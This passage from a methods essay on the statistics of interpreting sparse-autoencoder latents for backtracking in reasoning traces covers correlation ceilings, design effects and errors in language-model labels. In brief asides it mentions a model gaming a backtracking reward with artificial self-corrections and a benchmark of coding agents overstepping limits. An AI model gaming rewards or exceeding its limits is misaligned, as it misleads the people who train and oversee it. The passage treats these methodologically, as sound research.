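AUC ranks the broad latent first because it compares activity rates within the two groups and does not account for one group being 49 times larger. Average precision does account for group size. It averages the precision at successively lower activation thresholds, weighting each by the recall it adds. A random ranking scores about 0.02, the base rate. Average precision and correlation both rank the 90% / 5% latent higher. When the base rate is fixed, Cohen's $d$ and correlation rank latents identically because each is an increasing function of the other.

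No single metric is enough to describe a latent, but reporting both precision and recall on sentences at their natural base rate at least shows what kind of latent a team has found.

Agreement between annotators has the same weakness as accuracy. If two annotators each label 2% of sentences as backtracking and never choose the same ones, they still agree on 96% of sentences. Zhang and colleagues report agreement above 85% between their labeling methods, but that figure covers all steps, including those in the catch-all category "others".

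### Reading accuracy against a baseline

*Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation*, from March 2026, reports the baseline needed to interpret accuracy. The study trained small neural networks to predict from SAE latents whether a reasoning step is correct and whether it follows logically from the steps before it, and compared their accuracy with that of always guessing the more common class. GSM8K contains school word problems, and MATH-500 contains competition problems.

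| | Correctness, GSM8K | Correctness, MATH-500 | Logicality, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess the majority class | 70.5% | 70.7% | 55.1% |
| Token-level SAE, combined over the step | 74.4% | 86.9% | 67.4% |
| Step-level SAE for Qwen | 78.6% | 82.7% | 76.6% |
| Step-level SAE for Llama | 80.6% | 86.2% | 71.9% |

The 78.6% for Qwen on GSM8K is only 8.1 points better than guessing. A classifier could achieve that by recognizing 27% of the steps in the smaller class and all of those in the larger one. The study describes its gains over the baseline as at least 10%, which is true only in relative terms.

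Measured against the baseline, the token-level SAE also does better than the study's discussion suggests. Its latents predict correctness on MATH-500 16 points better than a naive guess and slightly better than both step-level SAEs, although the study concludes that they predict most properties of a step about as badly as the guess. The step-level SAEs have a clear advantage on logicality.

The study reports only accuracy for these two properties, so it is unclear how many incorrect steps the classifiers would catch. Accuracy would be even less informative for a label as rare as backtracking, because a classifier that never predicted backtracking would be 98% accurate.

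### The ceiling on the correlation

Let $p$ be the share of sentences that backtrack and $q$ the share in which a latent is active. For on/off activations, the correlation is

$$r = \frac{P(\text{both}) - pq}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\,q(1-q)}}.$$

$P(\text{both})$, the share of sentences that backtrack and activate the latent, cannot exceed the smaller of $p$ and $q$. If the latent is broader than the label, the best possible overlap is $p$, and the formula simplifies to

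$$r_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{p/(1-p)}{q/(1-q)}}.$$

If the latent is less common than the label, swap $p$ and $q$. The ceiling is always the square root of the ratio of the smaller odds to the larger, and it equals 1 only when the latent and the label are equally common.

The odds of backtracking are 1 to 49. A latent active in 10% of sentences has odds of 1 to 9, so its correlation with backtracking cannot exceed $\sqrt{9/49} \approx 0.43$. A latent active in 0.2% of sentences has odds of 1 to 499, so its maximum correlation is about 0.31. The broad and narrow latents in the table above both reach these maximums.

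Ranking by correlation therefore favors latents that fire about as often as the label occurs, and it can give similar scores to latents that fail in very different ways. A latent that fires on every backtracking sentence scores 0.43 even if four-fifths of the sentences it fires on are not backtracking. A latent that fires only on backtracking sentences, but misses four-fifths of them, scores 0.44.

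This is a problem if the dictionary splits backtracking among several latents, such as one for arithmetic slips and another for abandoned proofs. Ten latents with perfect precision that each covered a tenth of the backtracking sentences would score 0.31 each. The earlier candidate would rank above all ten, even though 62% of the sentences that activate it are false positives.

Graded activations can lift a broad latent above the ceiling if it activates much more strongly in backtracking sentences than elsewhere. This doesn't work for a narrow latent, because differences in strength among its active sentences only add variance unrelated to the label.

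Ranking latents separately within bands of similar activity rate is safer than dividing each correlation by its ceiling, because it compares narrow latents with other narrow ones. Dividing by the ceiling would give a perfect score to a latent that fires only once, in a backtracking sentence.

### Latents with a handful of firings

The normal approximation breaks down for very narrow latents, as the earlier example with three active sentences showed. Fisher's exact test gives exact probabilities by counting possibilities. It takes as given that the latent is active in $k$ sentences and that $K$ of the $N$ sentences backtrack. If activity and label are unrelated, every set of $k$ sentences is equally likely, so the probability that exactly $x$ of them backtrack is

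$$P(X=x) = \frac{\binom{K}{x}\binom{N-K}{k-x}}{\binom{N}{k}}.$$

The one-sided p-value is the sum of these probabilities from the observed $x$ upward. For three hits out of five, it is $7.7 \times 10^{-5}$, which is 100 times too large to pass the Bonferroni threshold for the dictionary.

Three hits out of three have a probability of $7.9 \times 10^{-6}$, which isn't low enough either. A latent needs at least four active sentences to pass, so the team can drop latents with fewer before looking at any labels.

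A common rule of thumb allows the normal approximation once the expected number of hits reaches five, which at a 2% base rate means 250 active sentences. But that rule is meant for ordinary significance levels, and a null latent with 250 active sentences still scores above 4.94 standard errors more than 100 times as often as the normal curve predicts. Fisher's test takes little compute, so the team may as well use it for every latent, after fixing the activation level that counts as active.

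### Why 20,000 sentences carry less information

Fisher's test, too, assumes independent sentences. In one trace that Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi reproduce, four consecutive lines count as backtracks, but they all belong to one episode. It runs from doubt about a result, through a contradiction and a suspected earlier mistake, to a conclusion about where the mistake must be.

They define a burst as a run of backtracks no more than 500 words apart. At their middle thresholds, about half of the backtracks in correct traces from the 2024 competition, and 80% of those in wrong traces, fall in bursts of two or more. This is weaker evidence of clustering than it sounds, because even independent backtracks would often fall within 500 words of each other, a span of more than 20 lines. The difference in rates between correct and wrong traces is better evidence.

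The intraclass correlation, $\rho$, measures this dependence as the share of the label's variance that lies between traces rather than within them. For the last twentieth of the 2024 traces, the gap between correct and wrong answers alone implies a $\rho$ of about 0.035. Differences among the correct traces, and among the wrong ones, would increase it.

If each trace has $m$ sentences, the variance of an average over all sentences grows by the design effect:

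$$1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

With 100 sentences per trace and $\rho = 0.05$, the design effect is 5.95. The 20,000 sentences therefore give as much information about the base rate as 20,000 / 5.95 ≈ 3,360 independent ones, which is the effective sample size. Longer traces would hardly help, because the effective sample size for 200 traces cannot exceed 200 / 0.05 = 4,000.

In *TRACES* (Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to stop reasoning models early, one model averaged 14 steps per trace on GSM8K and 469 on AIME. At $\rho = 0.05$, 20,000 steps would be worth about 12,100 independent steps on GSM8K and 820 on AIME, where the 20,000 steps would come from only 43 traces.

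The design effect for the correlation between a latent and a label depends on the product of their intraclass correlations. A latent for geometry is active throughout some traces and inactive in others, so its intraclass correlation is close to 1 and the full design effect of 5.95 applies. The largest correlation expected by chance in a dictionary of such latents rises from 0.03 to almost 0.08. If a latent's intraclass correlation is only 0.05, like the label's, the design effect is about 1.25, so no single correction fits the whole dictionary.

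### Resampling and splitting by trace

Resampling whole traces avoids having to estimate $\rho$ for every latent. For a bootstrap interval, the team:

1. draws 200 traces at random from the 200, with replacement;
2. keeps every sentence of each drawn trace, as often as the trace was drawn;
3. recomputes the latent's score;
4. repeats this 2,000 times and takes the range of the middle 95% of scores.

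Suppose a latent is active in 12 sentences, all of them backtracking, and all in one trace that keeps restarting the same calculation. Fisher's test gives a p-value of around $10^{-21}$, even though the evidence amounts to one trace. The bootstrap makes this clear, because about 37% of its samples don't contain that trace, and the latent never fires in those samples.

When several traces answer the same problem, the team should resample problems. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi's corpus has roughly two million lines, but they come from 60 problems with 100 traces each. A latent that responds to something in one problem could be active in all 100 traces for that problem.

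Splitting the data into search and confirmation sets needs the same care. If the team shuffles all sentences and puts half in the confirmation set, about six of the 12 firings land in each set. The latent then "replicates" with six hits out of six and a p-value of about $6 \times 10^{-11}$, but those hits come from a different part of the same episode. This is leakage, which means that information from the search data reaches the data that should test the result.

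Bogdan and colleagues trained a linear classifier to recognize their eight sentence categories from a model's activations. Because sentences from the same response are not independent, they put all sentences of a response in either the training data or the test data in each round of cross-validation. The classifier reached a macro-F1 of 0.71. F1 combines precision and recall for one category, and macro-F1 is its unweighted average over the categories. Always guessing "active computation" would be right for about a third of the sentences but would give a macro-F1 of only 0.06.

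Grouping by response may still be too loose, because the study's main analyses use 20 responses to ten problems, and responses to the same problem can share numbers, formulas and whole lines of argument. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi held out all 100 traces of a problem together and also excluded them from the data used to standardize features and choose cutoffs.

Sometimes even separate problems are not independent. The step-level SAE study used training data from GSM8K-Aug, a set of about 385,000 samples that GPT-4 produced by varying school word problems. A team searching such data would have to keep all variants of an original problem on the same side of the split.

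### Position, topic and length

New traces don't remove confounders, which are other properties that go along with backtracking.

Many step types have a typical place in the trace. Belkhiter and colleagues found that models restate the problem and recall definitions mostly before they first reach the correct answer, while they verify and conclude mostly afterwards. In *Thought Anchors*, problem setup comes on average about a tenth of the way through the trace and the final answer about nine tenths.

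Suppose 6% of sentences in the last fifth of the invented traces backtrack and 1% of the rest do, which gives 2% overall. A latent that responds only to position, and is active throughout the last fifth, has a correlation of 0.14 with backtracking and an AUC of 0.70. That AUC is higher than the earlier candidate's, although only 6% of the sentences that activate the position latent backtrack.

Comparing sentences only within the same fifth of the trace removes this advantage completely. Giving each trace's label sequence to another trace, as in the permutation test, also keeps the position latent from passing. But the position latent then scores about 0.14 in every shuffle, which raises the threshold for all other latents, so adjusting for position first is better.

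Topic can confound the correlation in a similar way. If a model struggles with combinatorics and therefore backtracks more, latents for combinatorics will correlate with backtracking. Subtracting each trace's average activation and average label before computing the correlation removes the effect of any property that stays constant within a trace.

Length matters most with maximum pooling, because a long sentence gives a latent more chances to fire. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi report a median of 14 words for lines with the lowest backtracking scores and 27.5 for lines scoring 60 to 70. A latent that fires at random on one token in 200 would be active in 7% of 14-token sentences and 13% of 28-token ones. If backtracking sentences were twice as long as the others, this latent would have a correlation of about 0.035 with the backtracking label, which is roughly the Bonferroni threshold for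 20,000 independent sentences. Its AUC would be only 0.53, so requiring a minimum effect size would exclude it.

Other reasoning steps can be confounders. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that when a model proposes an answer in the middle of a trace, a word such as "wait" or "but" follows at least half the time. A latent for proposing answers could look like a backtracking latent if it is still active in the next sentence.

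The team can control for several confounders together by fitting a logistic regression that predicts the label from position, length and trace, then testing whether adding the latent improves the prediction. This controls only for the confounders included in the regression, so it can't rule out ones that nobody measured.

### Balanced test sets

Researchers often avoid the problem of rare labels by testing on equal numbers of positive and negative examples. This leaves AUC the same on average but raises precision. For the latent that fires on 90% of positive examples and 5% of negative ones, precision is 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.05) ≈ 95% on a balanced set and 27% at the natural base rate.

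The conversion is easiest in odds:

$$\text{natural odds} = \text{test odds} \times \frac{\pi/(1-\pi)}{\pi_{\text{test}}/(1-\pi_{\text{test}})}.$$

A precision of about 95% is odds of 18 to 1. Dividing those odds by 49 gives 18 to 49, or 27%. The same formula converts the probabilities from a two-class classifier trained on balanced data to probabilities for natural text, provided they are accurate for the balanced data. An output of 50% becomes 2%, and 90% becomes about 16%.

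Precision at the natural base rate can't be calculated from balanced accuracy alone. The latent that is active in 90% of backtracking sentences and 5% of the others has a balanced accuracy of 92.5%, and so does a latent that is active in 86% and 1%. At the natural base rate, the second latent has a precision of 64%. Studies that use balanced sets should therefore report $T$ and $F$ separately.

They also need enough negative examples to estimate $F$. In a balanced set of 400 positive and 400 negative sentences, the earlier candidate would be active in about four of the negatives. With so few activations, the 95% interval for $F$ runs from about 0.3% to 2.5%, and the natural precision could be from 20% to 70%. Balancing the set discards 98% of the team's 19,600 negative sentences, which makes the estimate much worse.

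Oversampling repeats the rare examples to balance the classes without discarding any data. Copying each of the 400 backtracking sentences until there are 49 of each would match the 19,600 other sentences in number. But there would still be only 400 different backtracking sentences, and any p-value computed as if there were 19,600 would be far too small. The team also has to split the data before making the copies, or identical sentences will end up on both sides of the split.

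## Errors and circularity in labels written by language models

The calculations so far assume that all 400 backtracking labels in the invented search are correct. But a language model usually writes the labels, and even a model that seems accurate can get most of its backtracking labels wrong. Suppose it catches 80% of the 400 backtracking sentences and wrongly flags 2% of the 19,600 others. It then flags 320 sentences correctly and 392 incorrectly, so only 45% of its 712 backtracking labels are right.

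How much this harms the search depends on which sentences the annotator gets wrong.

### Errors unrelated to the latent

In the mildest case, the annotator's mistakes have nothing to do with the latent. Among backtracking sentences, it misses active and inactive ones equally often, and the same goes for its false flags. Let $a$ be the latent's activation, $Y$ the true label and $\hat Y$ the annotator's label. Then

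$$\mathrm{corr}(a,\hat Y) = \mathrm{corr}(a,Y)\cdot\mathrm{corr}(Y,\hat Y).$$

The second factor does not depend on the latent. If the annotator catches a share $h$ of the backtracking sentences and flags a share $e$ of the others, it is

$$\mathrm{corr}(Y,\hat Y) = (h-e)\sqrt{\frac{\pi(1-\pi)}{\hat\pi(1-\hat\pi)}},$$

where $\pi$ is the true base rate and $\hat\pi$ the share of sentences the annotator flags. Here $h-e$ is 0.78, $\pi$ is 0.02 and $\hat\pi$ is 0.0356, so the factor is about 0.59. The candidate with a true correlation of 0.33 scores only 0.19, and even a perfect backtracking latent would score 0.59.

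Because every correlation shrinks by the same factor, the latents keep their true ranking apart from sampling noise. Random errors also don't create false findings, since a latent unrelated to backtracking is also unrelated to random mistakes. But to detect a weak correlation, the team needs $1/0.59^2 \approx 2.9$ times as many sentences as it would with correct labels, so its 20,000 sentences are equivalent to about 6,900 correctly labeled ones.

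Most of that reduction comes from the false flags. If the annotator missed nothing but still flagged 2% of the other sentences, the factor would be 0.70. If it still missed 20% but flagged nothing wrongly, the factor would be 0.89. For a rare step type, an annotator that flags only clear cases is therefore usually better than one that also flags doubtful cases.

### Errors that follow the wording

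Now suppose the annotator flags every sentence containing "wait" as backtracking. In the invented traces, 600 sentences contain the word. Of these, 240 backtrack and 360 do something else, such as rereading the question. The table compares this annotator with one that makes random errors. Both correctly flag 320 backtracking sentences and wrongly flag 392 others.

| Sentences | Number | Flagged, random errors | Flagged, goes by "wait" |
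|---|---|---|---|
| "Wait", backtracks | 240 | 192 | 240 |
| "Wait", does not backtrack | 360 | 7 | 360 |
| No "wait", backtracks | 160 | 128 | 80 |
| No "wait", does not backtrack | 19,240 | 385 | 32 |

Consider two latents, one active in exactly the 600 "wait" sentences and one active in exactly the 400 backtracking sentences. Their correlations with the labels are:

| | True labels | Random errors | Goes by "wait" |
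|---|---|---|---|
| "Wait" latent | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.92 |
| Backtracking latent | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

With labels from the second annotator, the word detector easily beats a perfect backtracking latent.

Such errors can even make a latent that is unrelated to backtracking look like a real finding. Suppose 300 sentences contain "however" and six of them backtrack, which matches the base rate, so the word doesn't predict backtracking. If the annotator flags half of the 300, including those six, and labels everything else correctly, a latent for "however" has a correlation of 0.36 with the labels. That is higher than the candidate's true correlation. Testing on new traces won't reveal that the finding is false if the same annotator labels them.

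Published prompts suggest that this worry is realistic. In *CEDAR-GRPO*, Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026) trained small models to infer the best explanation for a set of observations, and used the language model Gemini 3 Flash to count backtracking in the models' reasoning traces. The prompt defines backtracking as dropping or updating an earlier hypothesis and then changing direction. Its examples include "Wait, that's wrong", "I made a mistake" and "Hold on, let me re-read the problem". A latent that detects the phrase "wait, that's wrong" will match these labels by construction. The third example doesn't fit the definition, since a model can reread a problem without dropping or updating a hypothesis.

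The prompt is more than a list of keywords. For example, it includes an instruction to ignore "however" when it doesn't signal an admission of error. Salimi and colleagues also decided against rewarding backtracking in training because a model could raise the count with artificial self-corrections. But the count is just as easy to misread when used only as a measurement. Over ten test datasets, it averaged about 0.7 per trace before training and 1.1 after, but we can't tell from the count alone whether the trained model revised its ideas more often or just wrote more phrases that sound like self-correction.

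Liang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Thinking Schemata Elicit Better Reasoning in Large Language Models*, define a "reasoning transition" as a shift between distinct perspectives, such as from geometric intuition to a formal derivation. They give "alternatively" and "on the other hand" as examples of the wording. They used another language model, Qwen3-Max, to mark the transitions in 885 solutions, then trained their own model to mark them as it writes. "Alternatively" is also one of the ten expressions in Galichin and colleagues' keyword search. A search that uses language-model labels can therefore be close to a keyword search with an unwritten list of keywords.

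Examples make an annotator more consistent, so a better prompt would keep them and add some in which the cue and the reasoning step don't occur together, such as "Wait, the question asks for the perimeter", which doesn't backtrack, and "This is getting nowhere, I'll try induction", which does.

### One model in several roles

Suppose a team uses the same language model to label the sentences, name each candidate latent from its top examples, and grade each name by using it to predict which new sentences activate the latent.

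If this model labels sentences containing "wait" as backtracking, the "wait" latent ranks first. The model then receives the latent's top examples, which all contain "wait", and names it "backtracking". To grade that name, the model predicts that the latent is active in the sentences it would label as backtracking, and it is nearly always right. The high correlation, plausible name and high grade all come from the same labeling mistake. A person reading the same 600 sentences carefully would find that 60% don't backtrack. The analysis is circular even if every step uses fresh traces, because the same model's judgments both select the latent and confirm it.

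A milder version arises when a model labels text that it wrote itself. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) examined how language-model agents reason in eight scientific domains. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one of the three models that produced the agents' traces, and it also labeled all of them, marking where an agent states a hypothesis, tests it or interprets a result. A model may interpret its own habitual phrases more generously than another model's, or simply differently.

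Claude labeled 88% of its own traces and 88% of GPT-4o's as containing evidence that the agent gathered and then ignored, so the results show no obvious favoritism. But Claude's labeling errors could still differ between the two sets, and detecting this would require people to label traces from both. The risk is greater in a feature search, because the latents come from the model that wrote the traces. If that model also labels the traces, any association it has learned between a phrase and a type of step can affect both the activations and the labels.

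### What agreement figures show

The usual evidence for label quality is agreement between annotators. Since raw agreement on a rare label is high almost automatically, many studies also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}.$$

$P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each annotator uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

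When one label dominates, the agreement expected by chance, $P_e$, is close to 1, and kappa can be tiny despite high agreement. Ríos-García and colleagues report 92.6% agreement and a kappa of 0.067 from a check by three experts on 25 of the agents' traces. These figures imply a chance agreement of about 92.1%. If two annotators used the rare label as often as each other, each would choose it for about 41 of 1,000 items, but both would choose it for only about four of the same items.

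The study also reports a PABAK of 0.853, a version of kappa that assumes 50% chance agreement. (One passage calls the 92.6% agreement PABAK, but PABAK should be 0.853 at that level of agreement.) PABAK reflects how rarely the experts disagreed overall, but the low kappa is more informative about the rare label because the experts hardly ever agreed on where that label belonged.

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a test of whether coding agents overstep their limits, has the same problem. Gemini 3 Flash's kappa with human annotators was 0.85 for one kind of violation but close to zero for two others. The study attributes the low values to the scarcity of violations. This is plausible, but it also means there is little evidence that the model can find the rare ones.

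Kappa is unstable in small samples too. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), which used 100 human-labeled texts for each of several social-science studies, warns that changing one label can dramatically shift Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa. If two annotators each flag two of 100 sentences as backtracking, their kappa is −0.02 with no sentence in common, 0.49 with one and 1 with both. A useful check needs dozens of backtracking sentences, which requires either a very large random sample or one that oversamples flagged sentences.

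*MR-ALIGN* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the more detailed checks of labels for reasoning steps. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-Chat give each step one or two of 15 labels, which include backtracking, self-verification and retrieval, and GPT-5 decides when they can't agree. To check the result, two doctoral students independently labeled 775 steps from 100 traces. The table gives the share of steps on which the label sets were identical, and the share on which one set contained the other.

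| | Identical | One contains the other |
|---|---|---|
| Student 1 and student 2 | 51.3% | 83.4% |
| Student 1 and the models' final labels | 45.8% | 88.7% |
| Student 2 and the models' final labels | 41.4% | 78.3% |
| DeepSeek-Chat and GPT-4o (separate sample of 12,294 steps) | 28.5% | 53.8% |

The models' final labels agree with each student about as well as the students agree with each other. Wang and colleagues prefer the second column because they want to estimate how models move between broad kinds of reasoning. That column's measure suits their purpose but is too lenient for a feature search. If one annotator writes "self-verification" and the other writes "self-verification, backtracking", it counts them as agreeing, although they disagree on whether the step backtracks.

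The kappas in the study, 0.51 and 0.83 for the two students, are almost the same as the raw agreement because they were calculated using a chance agreement of only about 1%. Two annotators who each picked a single label at random, according to the label frequencies in the training data, would agree about 13% of the time.

The same study shows how much the list of labels affects the measured frequency of a behavior. When GPT-5 described steps in its own words, 0.09% of the labels fell into the group that became "backtracking". When the models had to choose from the 15 fixed labels, backtracking made up 6.0%. Different models did the labeling in the two stages, which may explain part of the gap, but a base rate that changes more than sixtyfold between stages is hard to treat as a property of the traces.

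Agreement among people can also be low. In *Learning How to Cube* (2026), two experts and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each labeled 50 reasoning traces with the main problem-solving heuristic used in each trace. The experts had a kappa of 0.37 with each other, and of 0.45 and 0.48 with Claude. These figures support the paper's conclusion that Claude performs within the range of human disagreement, but a kappa of 0.37 also makes it doubtful that the categories are clear enough for anyone to label reliably.

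Judges can also agree with one another and still miss what happens inside the model. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a model's activations to estimate when it had settled on its answer, and compared this with when the answer appeared in the trace. They sorted the mismatches into five types. In the most common type, which made up 58% of detections, the text continued while the model's commitment to its answer barely changed. In only 1.4% of detections did the model settle on its answer at least two steps before stating it.

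Three language models that saw only the text agreed well with one another, scoring 0.78 on AC1, a measure designed to be less sensitive to dominant labels. But their agreement was no evidence that they could tell from the text what the activations showed. They assigned 82% of the cases they inspected to the second type, early settling, instead of the first. The activation-based labels aren't ground truth either. They depend on thresholds, and 68% of the mismatched steps fit more than one type, so some of the disagreement may be about definitions.

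Even a good kappa can't rule out cue-driven errors. The two invented annotators, one that makes random errors and one that relies on the word "wait", both agree with the true labels on 97.6% of sentences and have a kappa of 0.56. The first annotator's labels preserve the ranking of latents, but the second's put a word detector at the top.

### The "LLM hacking" study

The largest test of how such errors affect statistical conclusions comes from social science. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) generated 13 million labels by repeating 37 labeling tasks from published datasets, such as identifying a text's political slant, with 18 language models and five to seven prompts per task. "Hacking" refers to p-hacking, the practice of trying analyses until one is significant, but here it also covers accidental errors.

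They then tested 2,361 hypotheses of the form "this label is more common in group A than in group B". For each one, they ran one regression with the human labels and another with the language model's labels, and checked whether both led to the same conclusion at the 0.05 level. About half of the groups came from metadata, such as the author's sex. The others were defined by whether a text contained a certain keyword. Those comparisons are similar to a feature search, which tests whether a label is more common in sentences that activate a latent.

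| Labels from | False positives | Missed effects | Significant in the wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 26% | 32% | 5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 26% | 59% | 16% |
| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% |

The first column covers the hypotheses for which the human labels showed no significant difference, and gives the share for which the model's labels showed one. The other two columns are shares of the hypotheses for which the human labels did show a significant difference. Baumann and colleagues averaged the error rates for the two kinds of hypothesis and put the overall risk of a wrong conclusion at 31% for the best models and 50% for the smallest.

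Random labels miss nearly everything but produce few false positives. GPT-4o's labels are far more accurate but produce more than three times as many false positives, as one would expect if its errors depend on the text in ways that differ between the groups. In several tasks, language models' labels also did worse than labels with the same accuracy but purely random errors.

High accuracy gave limited protection against wrong conclusions. In one task, labels with an F1 of 0.93 still led to the wrong conclusion half the time. A regression explained only 15% of the variance in this risk, and accuracy accounted for only 8% of that explained share. Agreement among human annotators did not predict the risk either. Few-shot prompts and detailed instructions made almost no difference after controlling for accuracy.

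Researchers could easily manipulate results by choosing among models and prompts. For 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference, and for 68% of those with a real difference, at least one combination reversed it. The 94% figure is not surprising given up to 126 combinations per task and a false-positive rate of around 28%, but it shows why a team should settle on its annotator and prompt before the search.

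Some of these error rates are probably too high, because Baumann and colleagues treat a difference as absent if the human labels give a p-value above 0.05. A hypothesis at 0.06 therefore counts as a false positive if the machine labels give 0.04. Errors were most common near the threshold, where false positives approached 70%, but they remained frequent far from it. The study also removed texts on which human annotators disagreed, which made the labeling easier than it is in practice and may have lowered the error rates. Current models surely label more accurately than the older ones tested, but accuracy explained so little of the risk that it's hard to say how much safer their labels are.

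The study also compared small human samples with large machine-labeled ones. With 100 human labels and no machine labels, the false-positive rate was about 10%. Adding the human labels to the machine labels without correction left it at 30% to 38%. A small human sample can be more reliable despite its greater uncertainty, because a huge machine-labeled sample can give a very precise estimate of the wrong quantity. With 1,000 human labels alone, the overall risk was about 20%, lower on average than for any method that used machine labels.

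The invented team still has reason to keep its 20,000 machine labels, because a random sample of 100 sentences would contain only about two that backtrack, which is too few for any search.

### Correcting machine labels with a human subsample

Statisticians have developed ways to combine the two kinds of label. Prediction-powered inference starts with the machine labels and uses a random human-labeled subsample to estimate how far off they are. For the share of backtracking sentences, with machine labels for all $N$ sentences and human labels for $n$ of them, the estimate is

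$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat Y_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in H}(Y_i-\hat Y_i),$$

where $H$ is the human-labeled subsample. In the invented search, the machine labels give 3.56%. In a random sample of 1,000 sentences, people would find about 20 that backtrack where the machine flags about 36. The correction is −1.56 percentage points, and the estimate is 2%, as it should be.

This works however biased the machine labels are, as long as the human labels are right and the subsample is random. But it doesn't always save effort. The machine makes 472 errors on a label that applies to only 400 sentences, so the errors vary more across sentences than the label does. The standard error of the corrected estimate is 0.48 percentage points, compared with 0.44 for the 1,000 human labels alone.

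Giving the machine labels less weight solves this. If the team multiplies every $\hat Y_i$ in the formula by the best weight, here about 0.45, the estimate from 1,000 human labels becomes about as precise as one from 1,500 human labels alone. The gain depends on the correlation between machine and human labels, which is 0.59 in this example, and would be much larger with a better annotator.

Design-based supervised learning applies the same idea to regressions, and allows some sentences to have a higher chance of selection than others. It replaces each label with

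$$\tilde Y_i = \hat Y_i + \frac{R_i}{\pi_i}(Y_i-\hat Y_i).$$

$R_i$ is 1 if a person labeled sentence $i$ and 0 otherwise. Here $\pi_i$ is the probability that sentence $i$ is selected for human labeling, which must be known and above zero. When every sentence has the same probability of selection, the average of $\tilde Y_i$ is the estimate above. The team can use $\tilde Y_i$ as the outcome in a regression on a latent's activation, and the errors in the machine labels cancel on average.

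Unequal selection is useful for rare labels. The team could have people check 400 of the 712 flagged sentences and 600 of the 19,288 unflagged ones. The sample would then contain about 180 backtracking sentences instead of 20, and the standard error of the base rate would fall from 0.44 to about 0.27 percentage points. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the sentences the machine missed, because each one in the sample stands for 32 in the full set.

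Correcting precision with human labels is most informative for a single latent. For example, a latent that detects the word "wait" has a precision of 100% if the annotator labels every sentence containing that word as backtracking. If people check 100 of the sentences in which the latent is active and find that only about 40 backtrack, its corrected precision is about 40%.

Baumann and colleagues tested design-based supervised learning and a related method, confidence-driven inference, which samples more of the texts that the machine is likely to mislabel. Both methods reduced false positives substantially, and confidence-driven inference brought them down to the nominal 5% with as few as 100 human labels. But they missed more real effects than uncorrected labels did, by up to 60 percentage points. A correction for all 65,536 latents would be even noisier, so it makes sense to rank latents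 with the machine labels and keep the human labels for a short list.

Human annotators can also rely on cues such as "wait", and the correction would then pass on their errors. Showing them the surrounding sentences helps, and deleting "wait" from the text before they read it may help too.

### Annotators from different model families

Using language models from different companies as annotators is cheaper than hiring people, and it works well against random errors. If two annotators make independent errors, and each catches 80% of the true cases and wrongly flags 2% of the other sentences, keeping only the sentences that both flag leaves 256 correct labels and about eight wrong ones. The shrinkage factor improves from 0.59 to 0.78.

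But models from different companies learn from similar text, in which "wait" appears next to changes of mind. If both annotators flag every "wait" and differ only on the other sentences, the team keeps 280 correct labels and 360 wrong ones. The correlation of the "wait" latent then rises from 0.92 to 0.97. Adding the second annotator has therefore made the error larger, even though the high agreement makes the labels look more reliable.

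Using models from different families is more useful for avoiding the circularity that arises when one model labels the sentences, names the features and grades the results. Even then, the team should check whether the models rely on the same cue, for example by comparing how often each one flags sentences that contain "wait" but that people have judged not to backtrack.

### Comparing sentences that share a cue

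The most direct check is to compare backtracking sentences with other sentences while holding the cue fixed. The earlier candidate is active in 120 of the 400 backtracking sentences and 196 of the others. The table shows two latents that match these totals exactly, one responding to "wait" and the other to backtracking.

| Sentences | Number | Active, responds to "wait" | Active, responds to backtracking |
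|---|---|---|---|
| "Wait", backtracks | 240 | 120 (50%) | 72 (30%) |
| "Wait", does not backtrack | 360 | 180 (50%) | 4 (1%) |
| No "wait", backtracks | 160 | 0 (0%) | 48 (30%) |
| No "wait", does not backtrack | 19,240 | 16 (0.1%) | 192 (1%) |
| Correlation with true labels | | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Correlation with labels that go by "wait" | | 0.62 | 0.19 |

No score computed from the totals can distinguish the two latents, and the cue-driven labels strongly favor the wrong one. The first two rows show the difference. Among sentences that contain "wait", the first latent is active equally often whether or not the model backtracks, while the second is active about 27 times as often when it does.

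The labels for this comparison have to come from people, or at least from an annotator that doesn't rely on the cue. The annotator that relies on "wait" flagged all 600 sentences, so there are no unflagged sentences for comparison. Labeling a random 200 of the 600 by hand is manageable. About 80 of them would backtrack. The first latent would be active in about 40 of those 80 and 60 of the other 120, and the second in about 24 of the 80 and one of the 120. Fisher's test gives a p-value of around $4 \times 10^{-10}$ for the second latent, which would remain significant even after correction for the full dictionary.

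The third row is a useful second test, because a latent for the word "wait" should not be active in sentences without it. The annotator flagged 112 such sentences as backtracking. People could read them all in an hour or two and would find that 80 really backtrack. The second latent is active in about 24 of those 80, and the first in none.

Real traces seem to contain many examples for the comparison. In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, three reasoning models proposed an answer an average of five to nine times per trace, yet 84% to 89% of the traces contained only one distinct answer. Many of the "wait"s and "but"s that follow these proposals must therefore introduce a check that ends with the same answer. Some of those checks may still abandon a method partway, so a person would have to read them to decide which count as backtracking.

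The comparison controls only for the cue the team chose. A latent for the phrase "wait, that's wrong" would pass it, because that phrase is more common in "wait" sentences that backtrack than in those that don't. The team can look for such phrases in the sentences that activate the latent most strongly and repeat the comparison among sentences that contain each phrase, but the groups soon become too small to test. The team then has to write new sentences, in which it can change the wording and the reasoning separately.

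## Choosing layers, scores and features after seeing results

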